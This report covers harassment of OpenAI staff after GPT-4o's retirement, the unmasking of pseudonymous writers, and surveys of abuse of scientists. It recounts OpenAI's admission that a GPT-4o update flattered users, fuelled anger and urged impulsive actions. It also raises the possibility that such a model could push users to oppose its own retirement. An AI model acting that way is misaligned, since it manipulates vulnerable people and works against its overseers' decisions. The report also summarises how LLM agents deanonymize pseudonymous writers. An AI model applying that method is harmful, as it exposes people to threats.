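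## Abuse of company staff by users who lost a favourite model

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, upset thousands of customers on the same day, whereas the man in Oklahoma who threatened Anthropic was angry about his own refund. Many of the OpenAI customers could find the company's employees on X. Most pleaded, argued or cancelled their subscriptions. A few reportedly threatened staff, though the evidence for this is thin.

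### Two withdrawals in six months

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users found it unusually warm. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that as early as March 2025, before the company withdrew GPT-4o, Altman and other leaders received "an influx of puzzling emails" from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

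On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o without warning. Complaints filled Reddit, and by that Sunday Sam Altman had promised to bring the old model back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. He called the sudden removal a mistake. The model returned only for paying subscribers.

The quarrel continued because subscribers who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it. In late September the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation. In October, questions about GPT-4o overwhelmed all others at a livestreamed session with Altman, and he promised to keep it available to paying adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. When OpenAI invited Reddit users to ask about GPT-5.1 in November, The Decoder counted more than 1,200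 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. It would be wrong to call this harassment, because the criticism was aimed at a company that had asked for questions.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, with "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day". Given ChatGPT's size, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. In the *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), campaigners object that most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o. The complaint is fair, because the share was higher among users who had the choice. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. But 2% is still a small minority, and the objection doesn't show that OpenAI made the figure up.

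OpenAI retired the model because of safety concerns as well as low use. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The retirement set people who thought the model was dangerous against people who believed it was keeping them alive.

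### The reported threats

On November 10, 2025, between the two withdrawals, TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt*, a summary of a technology talk show segment, reported that OpenAI employees were receiving threatening messages from users angry about GPT-4o. It quotes no message, names no recipient, and attributes the account to someone it identifies as an employee of another company. It also describes people demanding the model's return, although paying subscribers still had it that week. The senders may have been free users who had lost it in August, or subscribers angry that the system kept switching them to other models, or the summary may be muddled.

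No OpenAI employee seems to have publicly described such a threat under their own name, and no police or court record of one is publicly known. Altman has talked about users' attachment to the model and the number of questions he gets about it, neither of which is a threat. The Decoder writes that fans "hounded" him in public forums, but its example is the October session. The threat that prompted OpenAI's shelter-in-place message later that November allegedly came from a former associate of Stop AI, not a disappointed customer.

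Still, some employees quite likely received threats. Hundreds of thousands of people used the model, some of them were in crisis, and even a few people sending threats could frighten an engineer. Employees also have reasons not to publicise threats, because doing so can attract more of them and complaining about distressed customers would look bad. But this argument rests on plausibility and doesn't indicate how many threats there were or how serious they were.

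Far more people protested peacefully than abused staff. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that over 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that thousands joined a private Reddit community for people who loved it, and quotes a user cancelling a subscription. Wu found 6,270 accounts posting under the hashtag #keep4o. If fifty people had sent threats, they would have equalled less than 1% of those accounts, and they might never have used the hashtag.

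Some messages would also be hard to classify. Suppose a user writes to an engineer, "I won't survive losing GPT-4o." The engineer may be badly shaken, and the user may need urgent help, but she has not threatened him. Counting her message with threats of violence would exaggerate the danger to staff and make a suffering person look like an aggressor.

### From a product change to an engineer's inbox

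Users were attached to the way GPT-4o talked, so a more capable replacement that talked differently could not satisfy them. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a user who had named the chatbot Rui and said, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide and that "Getting rid of it is evil." Anyone who believes a model saves lives has a reason to see the people who remove it as killers, which is how some safety advocates see the people who build dangerous models.

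The decision also looked reversible, because protest had reversed it once within days. OpenAI later confirmed that it had restored the model after "clear feedback" from subscribers, and Altman's October promise gave them another reason to expect that pressure would work. When a decision seems final, people may grieve and move to another product. But Wu classed only 2.3% of the usable #keep4o posts as mainly about alternatives, although *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to make their own. It was reasonable for OpenAI to listen to its customers in August, but giving way quickly and then removing the model again made another round of protest look worthwhile until the last day.

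Users can reach many OpenAI employees on X, where they post under their own names or well-known nicknames. An engineer who mentions a new coding tool can get replies about GPT-4o. In Lai's sample, 38.6% of replies went to Altman and another 10% to OpenAI's main account. Altman was a sensible target because he could restore the model. An engineer usually couldn't, but she may be the only person at the company who ever answers an angry user.

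TBPN Digest says that many of the messages to staff appeared to be AI-generated. A user who would have given up after one angry paragraph can ask a chatbot for twenty, each worded differently so that none looks copied. However, the machine-written style is weak evidence of a coordinated campaign. Wu found #keep4o posts in 38 languages, so some people may have used ChatGPT just to write to an American company in good English.

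GPT-4o may have encouraged users' anger as well as helping them express it. In a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI admitted that an April 2025 update had made the model validate doubts and ended up "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company soon withdrew the update, though The Decoder says the version that replaced it still flattered people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If the model agrees with an upset user that retiring it is unjust, she will probably become more certain of this, even if the model has no plan to save itself.

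Some users may have believed they were protecting the model. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a LessWrong essay about chatbot personas that claim to be sentient, suggested that people who post the personas' writing may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to beings in danger. This could explain why someone would pass on a model's pleas to its makers. But nobody has published the messages that OpenAI's staff received or the chats that produced them, so any account of GPT-4o's part in the abuse is a guess.

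### What the studies of #Keep4o measured

Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected the public English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers independently read all the posts and developed a list of ten codes, such as "companionship attribution". Each then applied the codes to every post. About 27% of posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, about 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6% expressed both. Most posts, 59%, fitted none of the codes.

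Lai measured protest separately by searching the posts for set phrases. About 16% of all posts used the language of rights, choice or consent, and about 14% used the language of grief, attachment or betrayal. Of the posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The coercive group contained only 31 posts, and Lai presents the result as an association. In its press release, the #keep4o movement seriously overstates the result by treating it as proof that the revolt was "mathematically predictable". People who write "forced" may simply be more likely to write "rights" as well.

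Neither Lai nor Wu measured abuse. None of Lai's ten codes covers insults or threats, and the sample ends three months before the reported threats to staff. One post in the sample, addressed to Altman, reads "This feels cruel, Sam", a reproach that a chief executive can reasonably expect. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so the 231 replies to Altman came from fewer than 231 people.

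Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but it is even less suited to finding abuse. It leaves out replies and quote posts, where a user would be most likely to attack an employee. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, classified the posts, and checks on its accuracy are unfinished. Among posts that made a demand, 46% were calls for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% were calls for access to the model. About 13% were objections to people portraying GPT-4o's users as addicted, delusional or fake. A study of abuse would have to collect the replies to employees' posts, and ideally the private messages they received, and have people judge which were threatening.

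### The movement's complaints about OpenAI

The campaigners believe they are the ones who were wronged. According to their press release, Altman promised "plenty of advance notice" in August 2025 before any future removal, and said in October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". The company then gave them 15 days, which supports their complaint about notice, because that is not plenty for someone who has built a business or a daily routine around a product. Having "no plans" to remove the model did not rule out removing it later, but The Decoder also understood Altman to have promised continued access for paying adults.

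The press release goes much further and accuses OpenAI of "strategic theft", meaning that the company knowingly made false promises to keep subscribers through the holiday season. It offers little evidence of intent apart from the order of events, which would have been the same if OpenAI had hoped in October to make the model safe and had given up by January. OpenAI said that it "didn't make this decision lightly", and the Journal reported that staff had worked on how to announce the decision respectfully.

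The complaint about mockery has some independent support. On November 6, 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Wu confirms the wording, that roon worked at OpenAI, and that the post was later deleted. The campaigners say roon was replying to a user in obvious distress, which Wu does not confirm. The remark was about software, but to someone who regarded the model as a friend, an employee was wishing that friend dead. Roon had earlier shown what looks like real concern about the model, writing in August 2025 that "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me" (preserved in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

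TBPN Digest reported the threats four days later. The post may have provoked some of them, but nobody has shown that it did, and users had already been angry for months.

The press release is the only source for the other accusations against staff, and it includes no reply from the people accused. According to the release, one employee had ChatGPT analyse a paying subscriber's tone and posted the unflattering result, and another advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach for the day of the retirement. The release also says that in February 2026 roon posted a parody of the Sermon on the Mount that included a "Keep 4o" heckler, and answered a warning about provoking people with "Just love kicking the hornets nest so much".

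If these accounts are accurate, the post about the subscriber is the most troubling, because it ridiculed one identifiable customer in front of an employee's followers. It could easily have started a pile-on, and a subscriber has much less protection than a company's staff. Campaigners have to put up with mockery of their cause, such as the funeral and the parody, however unkind the timing. Although the mockery does not excuse the threats, OpenAI could reasonably tell employees not to mock individual customers, and that would be worth doing even if no threats had followed.

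The press release has a similar fault. It names individual employees, gives their account names and links to copies of posts they had deleted. It quotes what people said publicly under their own accounts, so this is not doxxing, and it does not ask anyone to contact them. It demands access, an apology and the release of the model for others to run, and backs these demands with a mass cancellation of subscriptions. But its audience was thousands of upset people, and it could have made its case about OpenAI's culture without giving them a list of individuals to be angry with.

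### Withdrawals by other companies

Users of other products have grieved similarly, but no comparable reports of threats to staff have emerged. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw three Claude 3 models and shut them off two months later. On August 2, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse, with eulogies and a mock resurrection ritual. Platformer, whose writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, mentions no abuse of the company's employees. The mourners organised this funeral themselves, which probably explains why it caused none of the offence that the OpenAI employee's invitation did.

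Lai also describes earlier research on two companion apps, Replika, which removed erotic role-play in 2023, and Soulmate, which shut down. Users of both spoke of death, and Replika's users also spoke of betrayal. Those studies were designed to examine grief, so the absence of abuse from their findings is weak evidence that none occurred.

If GPT-4o was different, there are several possible reasons. ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Claude 3's users had two months to prepare, and Soulmate's users had no precedent for getting their companion back. OpenAI gave no notice the first time it removed GPT-4o, reversed the decision within days, and employed people who argued with users in public. With only one well-known case, and no count of the threats in it, it is impossible to say which of these mattered most.

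## Unmasking pseudonymous writers

Many people write about AI under pseudonyms, including the OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". A pseudonym can prevent an employer from learning a writer's opinions, or angry readers from finding the writer's home. Two disputes over pseudonyms drew most of the attention. One concerned Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, was popular in the technology industry partly because it discussed AI. The other concerned "Beff Jezos", the best-known accelerationist account on X.

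### Scott Alexander and The New York Times

The blogger Scott Alexander writes under his first and middle names. In his January 2021 essay *Still Alive*, he explains why he left out his surname. He had blogged under his full name in the early 2010s. An interviewer for a psychiatry job looked him up and asked whether having a blog made him unprofessional. He failed to get a training position that year, deleted the blog, started again under the pseudonym and found a position the year after. He also didn't want patients to read his daily thoughts, because many psychiatrists believe that knowing the therapist personally interferes with treatment. He had received death threats, and he worried about "swatting", a hoax call that sends armed police to someone's home.

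In June 2020 Alexander (2020) told his readers that a technology reporter at The New York Times was planning a mostly positive article about his blog and intended to print his surname. He deleted all 1,557 posts, leaving only this explanation. About 513,000 people read it, roughly 7,500 signed a petition asking the paper not to name him, and many cancelled their subscriptions.

The Times never gave Alexander a consistent reason for refusing him anonymity. Four of its journalists wrote to him privately, and they disagreed about whether the reporter was following the paper's rules, breaking them or not subject to any. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* objects that the paper had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar cases. The reporter, Cade Metz, gave his own reasons to ZMD in a March 2024 conversation, published as *My Interview With Cade Metz on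 His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz said that once someone is influential enough to write about, a reporter should withhold facts only for a very good reason, such as real danger. He said the ethics of psychiatry were Alexander's issue and not his, and that finding the surname had taken him "less than five minutes".

The point about five minutes is weaker than it sounds, because Metz started from the blog and looked for the name, whereas a patient or an employer starts from the name. Alexander had left old material online under his full name so that casual searchers would find it instead of the blog. A Times article containing both his full name and the blog would have connected them for anyone who looked him up.

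Alexander admits that his case has a weakness too. He writes that anonymity let him feel "safe and comfortable" but probably wasn't necessary to keep him alive. He thinks he should not have had to prove that it was. In his view, a newspaper needs a good reason to name someone, and the Times had assumed that he needed one to stay anonymous.

The Times published nothing that summer. People phoned the clinic where Alexander worked to try to get him fired, and he resigned, partly to spare his colleagues. In January 2021 he revealed his surname, Siskind, moved his writing to Substack and opened a low-cost psychiatric practice. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this a "triumphant return". Alexander later said he had made a lot of money on Substack, but he had also lost a job and a five-figure sum in advertising and donations. He had left his job and improved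 his security before he revealed his name, so his success doesn't show that his fears were groundless.

Alexander had already released his real name by the time the Times printed it in its February 2021 profile. The profile was critical, and said among other things that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, a writer known for linking race and IQ. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray only about poverty and a basic income, and accused the paper of retaliating against him for his protest. Metz told ZMD that what he wrote was true and had much more reporting behind it. Alexander's evidence of retaliation is mostly the order of events and warnings from unnamed people. *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the controversy, sensibly treats the fairness of the profile and the decision to name him as separate questions, since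 a paper could be wrong to name someone even in a fair article.

The protest was probably also hard on at least one Times editor. Alexander had asked his readers to email a technology editor, assuming that assistants would sort the messages. By his estimate, hundreds or thousands of emails instead reached one person's work inbox. He called this "probably pretty harrowing" and apologised. Most of the emails may have been polite, since readers who copied Alexander in often praised him, but an editor receiving that many can't easily tell which senders are dangerous. After the profile appeared, Alexander asked readers not to cause trouble for the journalist.

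### Beff Jezos and Forbes

"Beff Jezos" and another anonymous account, "bayeslord", wrote the manifesto of effective accelerationism. On December 1, 2023, Forbes identified "Beff Jezos" as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, an AI hardware company that was still operating in secret.

Verdon explained his secrecy later that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He said his division of Google had forbidden staff to discuss their work even with colleagues, and he had kept the habit when he started his company. He wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his job or achievements, and he enjoyed building an audience from nothing. He also said AI executives cared what his community thought, and anyone who knew his name would know "where to apply pressure".

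The reporters matched Verdon's voice in recorded talks to that of "Beff Jezos" in live audio conversations on X. According to Verdon, they also searched company filings, looked at his private Facebook account, and pooled their notes to work out the rest. They contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. Checking facts with investors is ordinary reporting, but it is alarming for a startup founder, who depends on them. Verdon says he felt "cornered" and decided to confirm that he ran the account.

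Forbes told Verdon that his identity was of public interest. Pirate Wires (2023), after reviewing emails from the reporter, Emily Baker-White, wrote that she and her editors had made that decision together. According to Pirate Wires, her article described his pseudonymous account as "leading" a movement sweeping Silicon Valley, and its ideas as "extreme". Verdon thought the reason was his audience, which had just reached 50,000 followers.

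Pirate Wires accused Baker-White of using an interview that Verdon gave under "extreme emotional duress" and of wildly implying that his posts were close to white supremacy. It asked whether anyone in the technology industry should speak to Forbes again. Baker-White had not answered its request for comment by the time it published, but her colleague Alex Konrad, who contributed to the Forbes article, had defended the article on X. This is harsh criticism of a reporter's work, which she could answer in print, and a call to refuse interviews is lawful protest.

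Other critics turned to Community Notes, X's system that lets volunteers add corrections to posts. A proposed note said that Forbes had "engaged in the act of 'doxing'" and that people broadly considered this unethical. The Birdwatch Archive (2023), which preserves X's public data on the notes, shows that a volunteer rated it helpful on December 2. Somebody proposed the same text for another post the next day, and that copy stayed at "needs more ratings", according to a second Birdwatch Archive page. It is unclear whether ordinary users saw the first one. Fortune (2025) reports that a study of 1.76 million notes found that X left more than 90% of them unpublished. The note therefore shows that some volunteers objected, but not that X or a broad range of its users agreed.

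Verdon fared well after the unmasking, at least at first. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he posted a photograph under his own name the next day. He also disclosed that he was running a company. Soon afterwards, Studio Dirt reported that he had 67,100 followers, about a third more than he said he had when he was unmasked. By the end of the month he had discussed his ideas at length on one of the best-known technology podcasts. He had predicted that being unmasked would make him write less freely, and these events don't show whether it did.

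### Whether publishing a name is doxxing

Fridman told Verdon that he had thought "doxxing" meant revealing where someone lives, while Verdon used it for revealing anything a person wants to keep private. Both uses are common. *Thinking Outside the Dox*, a 2022 law article, found that seven American states had passed laws against doxxing by the end of 2021, and that legislators had generally used the word to mean revealing home contact details, especially those of police officers and others whose work makes enemies. By that definition, neither the Times nor Forbes doxxed anyone, but what Forbes did fits Douglas's category of "deanonymizing" doxxing exactly.

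The Community Note defined doxxing much more broadly, as publishing any personally identifiable information online without consent. That definition can't explain what is wrong with doxxing, since it would also apply to almost every news report that names a politician against their wishes. The narrow definition leaves out too much, because an abusive former partner who learns the name behind an account may need no further help to find its owner.

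The dispute over the word "doxxing" matters little, and "unmasking" avoids it. Pirate Wires, despite the accusation in its headline, makes the same point when it complains that arguing about the word distracts people from asking whether the journalist should have unmasked the writer.

### When naming a writer is justified

The argument for naming pseudonymous writers is that a blogger whom executives read can change what companies build, and readers can't check the blogger for conflicts of interest without knowing who it is. The argument is stronger when the writer has a financial interest. Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", argued against heavy regulation of AI while founding a company that stood to gain from a growing AI industry. His views may have been sincere, but a reader would want to know about the company. Journalists who wrote to Alexander also said that their work consists largely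 of revealing things that people would rather hide, and that reporters had long tried to identify figures such as Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin.

Alexander answers that most people don't set out to become influential. They start a blog, their audience grows, and at some point they lose a protection they had relied on from the beginning. He cites Richard Horton, a British police officer who wrote a prizewinning blog about his work. The Times of London revealed his name and, by Alexander's account, his chief made him delete the blog to keep his job, so the public lost his reports on policing. A pseudonym can also help readers by making them assess an argument without first looking up the author's employer or politics.

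The two sides partly agree. Metz accepts that serious danger is a reason to withhold a name. Alexander would allow naming for a "compelling public interest", and he asks whether the person is harming anyone. Verdon believes that people who release AI systems should be liable for what those systems do, so he does not oppose accountability in general. These positions suggest a four-factor test, applied here to both writers' circumstances before anyone published their names.

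| Factor | Scott Alexander | Beff Jezos |
|---|---|---|
| Power: can the writer affect what companies or governments do? | Some, through influential readers | Some, as leader of a movement with rich supporters |
| Conduct: has the writer used the pseudonym to deceive or harm people? | No evidence of it | No abuse shown, but readers couldn't see a business interest |
| Danger: what could happen to the writer? | Threats, loss of a job, harm to patients' treatment | Pressure on a young company and its investors |
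| Relevance: would the name tell readers something they need? | Very little | Yes, the link to an AI company |

Alexander's case for anonymity is the stronger one. His surname would have told readers almost nothing about his arguments, and he was happy for the paper to report that he was a psychiatrist. The calls to his clinic showed that the risk to his job was real. Metz is right that the blog was influential, and he noted that it came up in OpenAI's response to Elon Musk's lawsuit. That influence was a reason to write about the blog and criticise it, but the Times could have done both using the name all the blog's readers knew.

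Forbes had a better case for naming Verdon, though a narrow one. Verdon himself said that AI executives cared what his community thought, which is hard to reconcile with Pirate Wires' description of him as a man with "so little influence or power". The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, had also adopted the movement's label. Fifty thousand followers would not have been enough to justify naming him, since plenty of people who post jokes have more, but his company tips the balance. Anyone who thinks readers have no claim to know about a writer's business interests will weigh this differently, as will anyone who thinks Forbes could have described the business without naming him.

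The decision to unmask a writer is much easier when the account is deceptive. If Tyler Johnston and Taylor Lorenz are right that Build American AI was behind "John Doomer", an X account that posed as a safety advocate, readers badly needed to know that. Johnston and Lorenz could expose the account by naming the organisation, without naming any employee who wrote the posts.

### What language models changed

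Forbes needed several reporters and a comparison of recordings to identify one man. Pseudonyms used to protect most writers because nobody would put that much effort into identifying them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) showed that large language models can do much of this work automatically, for $1 to $4 per person in tests on the open web.

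A model picks out revealing details from someone's posts, such as a profession or an unusual interest. The system then searches for people with similar details, and a model compares the most likely candidates and either names one or gives no answer. A skilled investigator would notice the same details, and the models' main advantages are lower cost and greater speed.

Precision and recall measure how well this works. Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom it identifies correctly. A system that guesses only when its confidence is very high has high precision and lower recall.

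In the open-web test, the researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67% recall) and named the wrong person 25 times (90% precision). On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall ranged from 25% to 52% and precision from 72% to 90%.

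The researchers also tested the agent on people who had not revealed their identities. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research, and it appeared to get nine right and two wrong. Nobody could fully confirm these matches, because the researchers had to judge them by hand. Still, the scientists might reasonably have thought the study was anonymous.

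The researchers then compared language models with an older approach, adapted from an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Unlike language models, which can use ordinary prose, the older approach needs data in neat categories, such as a list of cities or ratings. It gives extra weight to rare matches. The table gives recall when the systems are set to be right 99% of the time.

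| Task | Possible matches | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Hacker News account of a person with a known LinkedIn profile | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match users across film communities on Reddit | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later comments, at least a year apart | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |

The first task should worry people in Alexander's position most, because it involves starting with a real name and finding the secret account. Suppose the bank that employs Tern, the imaginary blogger, wants to know whether any of its staff write about AI. It once would have needed a tip or a lucky search, but it already has its employees' names and careers, and could now check all of them for a modest sum.

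In the film results, the system found 3.1% of matches at 90% precision when a user had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% when the user had mentioned ten or more in both. A prolific blogger is therefore far easier to identify than someone who comments twice a year.

These figures probably overstate the danger to careful writers. People who link their accounts to LinkedIn have little interest in hiding, and their posts may reveal more about them even after a researcher removes the obvious clues. Two halves of one person's Reddit history are also more alike than a professional profile and a secret account would be. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training. However, giving a model more time to reason raised recall in the LinkedIn task from 36.0% to 45.1%, which memory alone would not easily explain and which suggests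 that stronger models will do better.

A further difficulty is that the main tests always included the right answer among the candidates. Real searches often don't. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = (m × c) ÷ (m × c + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of accounts whose owner is among the candidates. The system names the owner correctly for a share c of those accounts and wrongly for a share w. It also wrongly names someone for a share f of the remaining accounts. Suppose c is 50%, and w and f are each 1%. Precision is 98% if every owner is among the candidates, 83% if one in ten is, and 33% if only one in a hundred is, so in the last case most of the names would be wrong. An attacker can compensate by guessing only in the clearest cases. In the researchers' tests, a system that did this still found 9% of the matches at 90% precision when only one account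 in 10,000 had a match.

At 90% precision, a list matching 1,000 pseudonymous accounts to real people would contain about 100 wrong names. Forbes asked Verdon for confirmation before it published, but someone who wants to harass a writer may not check, and an uninvolved person could start receiving threats meant for that writer.

Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonymity "does not provide meaningful protection online". That goes too far, because their own system missed about 97% of the film fans when it had to be nearly certain, but the conclusion is a fair warning to anyone who has posted for years about their work. They did not release their code. They doubt that AI companies can reliably block such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

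Easy unmasking also undermines the obvious compromise between a newspaper and a pseudonymous writer, which is to print the relevant facts without the name. Forbes could have described "Beff Jezos" as a former Google quantum computing engineer with a new AI hardware company. Few people fit that description, and a reader with an AI agent might have identified him that evening. An editor who agrees to protect a writer now also has to make the description vague, which gives readers less of the information that made the writer's identity worth reporting.

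## What surveys of climate and COVID-19 scientists show

Surveys can, at least in principle, show how often ordinary researchers face abuse. Cases like those of Timnit Gebru and Scott Alexander can't, because reporters picked them for being unusual. Several surveys since 2021 have covered climate scientists and COVID-19 researchers, whose fields resemble AI in that politicians and the public argue over what the research implies. The share of scientists reporting some hostility varies from 38% to 81% across the main surveys, largely because they approached different people and counted different things.

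### Whom the surveys asked

In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed scientists who had spoken publicly about COVID-19. According to Times Higher Education, some were contacts of science media centres in Britain, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and New Zealand, which put reporters in touch with experts. Others had spoken to the media in the United States or Brazil. Nature adapted its questions from an Australian survey and asked about trolling, threats, distress and willingness to give more interviews. Its features editor conceded in *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* that the respondents had chosen to take part and were not a random sample.

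In a survey reported in March 2022, the journal Science instead wrote to 9,585 people who had published on COVID-19 and asked about the previous two years, according to Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic*. Many people who publish scientific papers never meet the public, so lower figures than Nature's were to be expected.

The campaign group Global Witness surveyed climate scientists around the world about online abuse for its report *Global Hating* (2023). The group wants social media companies to stop amplifying harmful content, which gives it an interest in the result.

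The best sample comes from Germany. In *Anfeindungen gegen Forschende*, Blümel (2024) surveyed a random sample of researchers from every discipline and rank in late 2023 and asked which of nine kinds of hostility they had ever experienced.

| Survey | Usable replies | Any hostility | Serious threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, scientists in the media on COVID-19 | 321 | 81% had at least occasional personal attacks | 15% death threats, 22% threats of physical or sexual violence |
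| Science, authors of COVID-19 papers | 510 | 38% | 3.5% death threats |
| Global Witness, climate scientists | 468 | 39% | About 7% threats of physical violence |
| Blümel, researchers of all kinds in Germany | 2,621 | 45% | 2% threats of violence or death, or similar offences |

The 3.5% figure represents eighteen people, according to an NBC News report quoted in *Almost 2 in 5 Covid-19 researchers have faced harassment, survey finds* (Nagel, 2022). The 7% figure is a share of all respondents, converted from Global Witness's figures for scientists who had faced abuse, which were 19% of the women and 16% of the men. About four in ten respondents had faced any abuse.

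Much of what the German 45% figure counts is milder than harassment. The most common complaint, from 35% of researchers, was of condescending remarks or deliberately hurtful criticism of their competence, and one such remark was enough to count. Only 7% reported hate speech and 6% verbal threats. The period a survey covers also affects its results. When the American Association for the Advancement of Science asked its members about their whole careers, 51% of those who answered reported harassment of some kind.

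### What a low response rate does to the result

Someone who has received a death threat has a reason to fill in a questionnaire about harassment, and someone with nothing to report may delete the email. Science's survey shows how much this could matter. Of the 9,585 people it wrote to, 510 replied, a response rate of 5.3%. About 194 of them (38%) reported an attack, and nobody knows what happened to the other 9,075. If none of those had faced an attack, the true rate would be

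194 ÷ 9,585 = 2.0%

If all of them had, it would be

(194 + 9,075) ÷ 9,585 = 96.7%

Neither extreme is believable, but the replies alone can't exclude anything in between. A more useful calculation asks how much keener the targets of attacks were to reply. If r is the rate among people who replied, and targets were k times as likely to reply as everyone else, then

true rate = r ÷ (r + k × (1 − r))

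If 38% of respondents report abuse and targets are twice as likely as others to reply, the true rate is 23%. If targets are five times as likely to reply, it is 11%. The survey could also understate the rate, since people who have had a lot of abuse may avoid unexpected emails from strangers. If targets are half as likely to reply, the true rate is 55%. Overstatement is more likely, and Peetz, Murray and colleagues (2024) suspected it in their own survey, reported in *Stress and Quits Among Intimidated Scientists*.

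In 2020, survey invitations from Peetz and colleagues reached about 70,000 scientists, and 2.9% gave usable answers. Of those, 41% said they had experienced intimidation since 2015, but the researchers explicitly declined to generalise this figure to all scientists.

Recruiting through a social network creates a different bias. *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment* recruited its 359 American respondents on Twitter in 2022, so it missed people who had already left the site because of abuse and doctors who had never used it. Becker's reports that 66% of the respondents had faced harassment on social media and 18% had been doxxed. Figures on doxxing are rare, but this one covers only doctors who were still on Twitter and willing to answer. Blümel's random sample avoids the bias of recruiting on Twitter, though people could still ignore the invitation.

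### Media exposure and sex

Comparisons between groups in a survey can be informative even when response bias makes the overall rate unreliable. According to Desdemona Despair, a blog that reproduces part of Global Witness's findings, 73% of climate scientists who appeared in the media at least once a month had experienced online abuse, compared with 12% of those who had never appeared. By the formula above, the first group's true rate could be as low as 12% only if its targets of abuse were about 20 times as likely to reply as its other members. That is hard to believe, even though the groups contained only about 60 and 90 people.

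A survey by *Science* also found more harassment among researchers who got more attention from social media, the news or policymakers. In Spain, 53% of scientists who discussed climate change in the media and 74% of those who discussed COVID-19 reported harassment or insults, according to Catalan News' *Over half of climate scientists speaking in media face harassment or insults* (2024). Media exposure may not fully explain the harassment, because scientists who appear in the media every month are probably also more senior and more outspoken.

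Sex seems to affect the content of abuse more than its frequency. Among the abused climate scientists, 34% of women and 3% of men said that attackers had targeted their sex or gender a great deal or a fair amount, but threats of physical violence were nearly as common among men as among women. In Germany, 6.5% of men and 4.8% of women reported verbal threats, while women more often reported discrimination. Some surveys find that women face more harassment overall, including a 2022 survey of 2,488 academics in Flanders by VUB, a Brussels university, but that survey also counted harassment at work.

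### Health, silence and help

Of the 183 climate scientists who had experienced abuse, 51% reported anxiety and 21% reported depression, according to PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023). Those reporting anxiety were about a fifth of everyone who answered the survey. In Nature's survey, more than 40% of all respondents reported emotional or psychological distress.

Hostility from colleagues may be more stressful than hostility from strangers, perhaps because it is harder to avoid. Peetz et al. found that half of the scientists whose worst incident came from inside their organisation were often stressed by it, compared with a third of those whose worst incident came from outside. Online abuse on its own appeared to cause the least stress of the nine forms of intimidation they studied.

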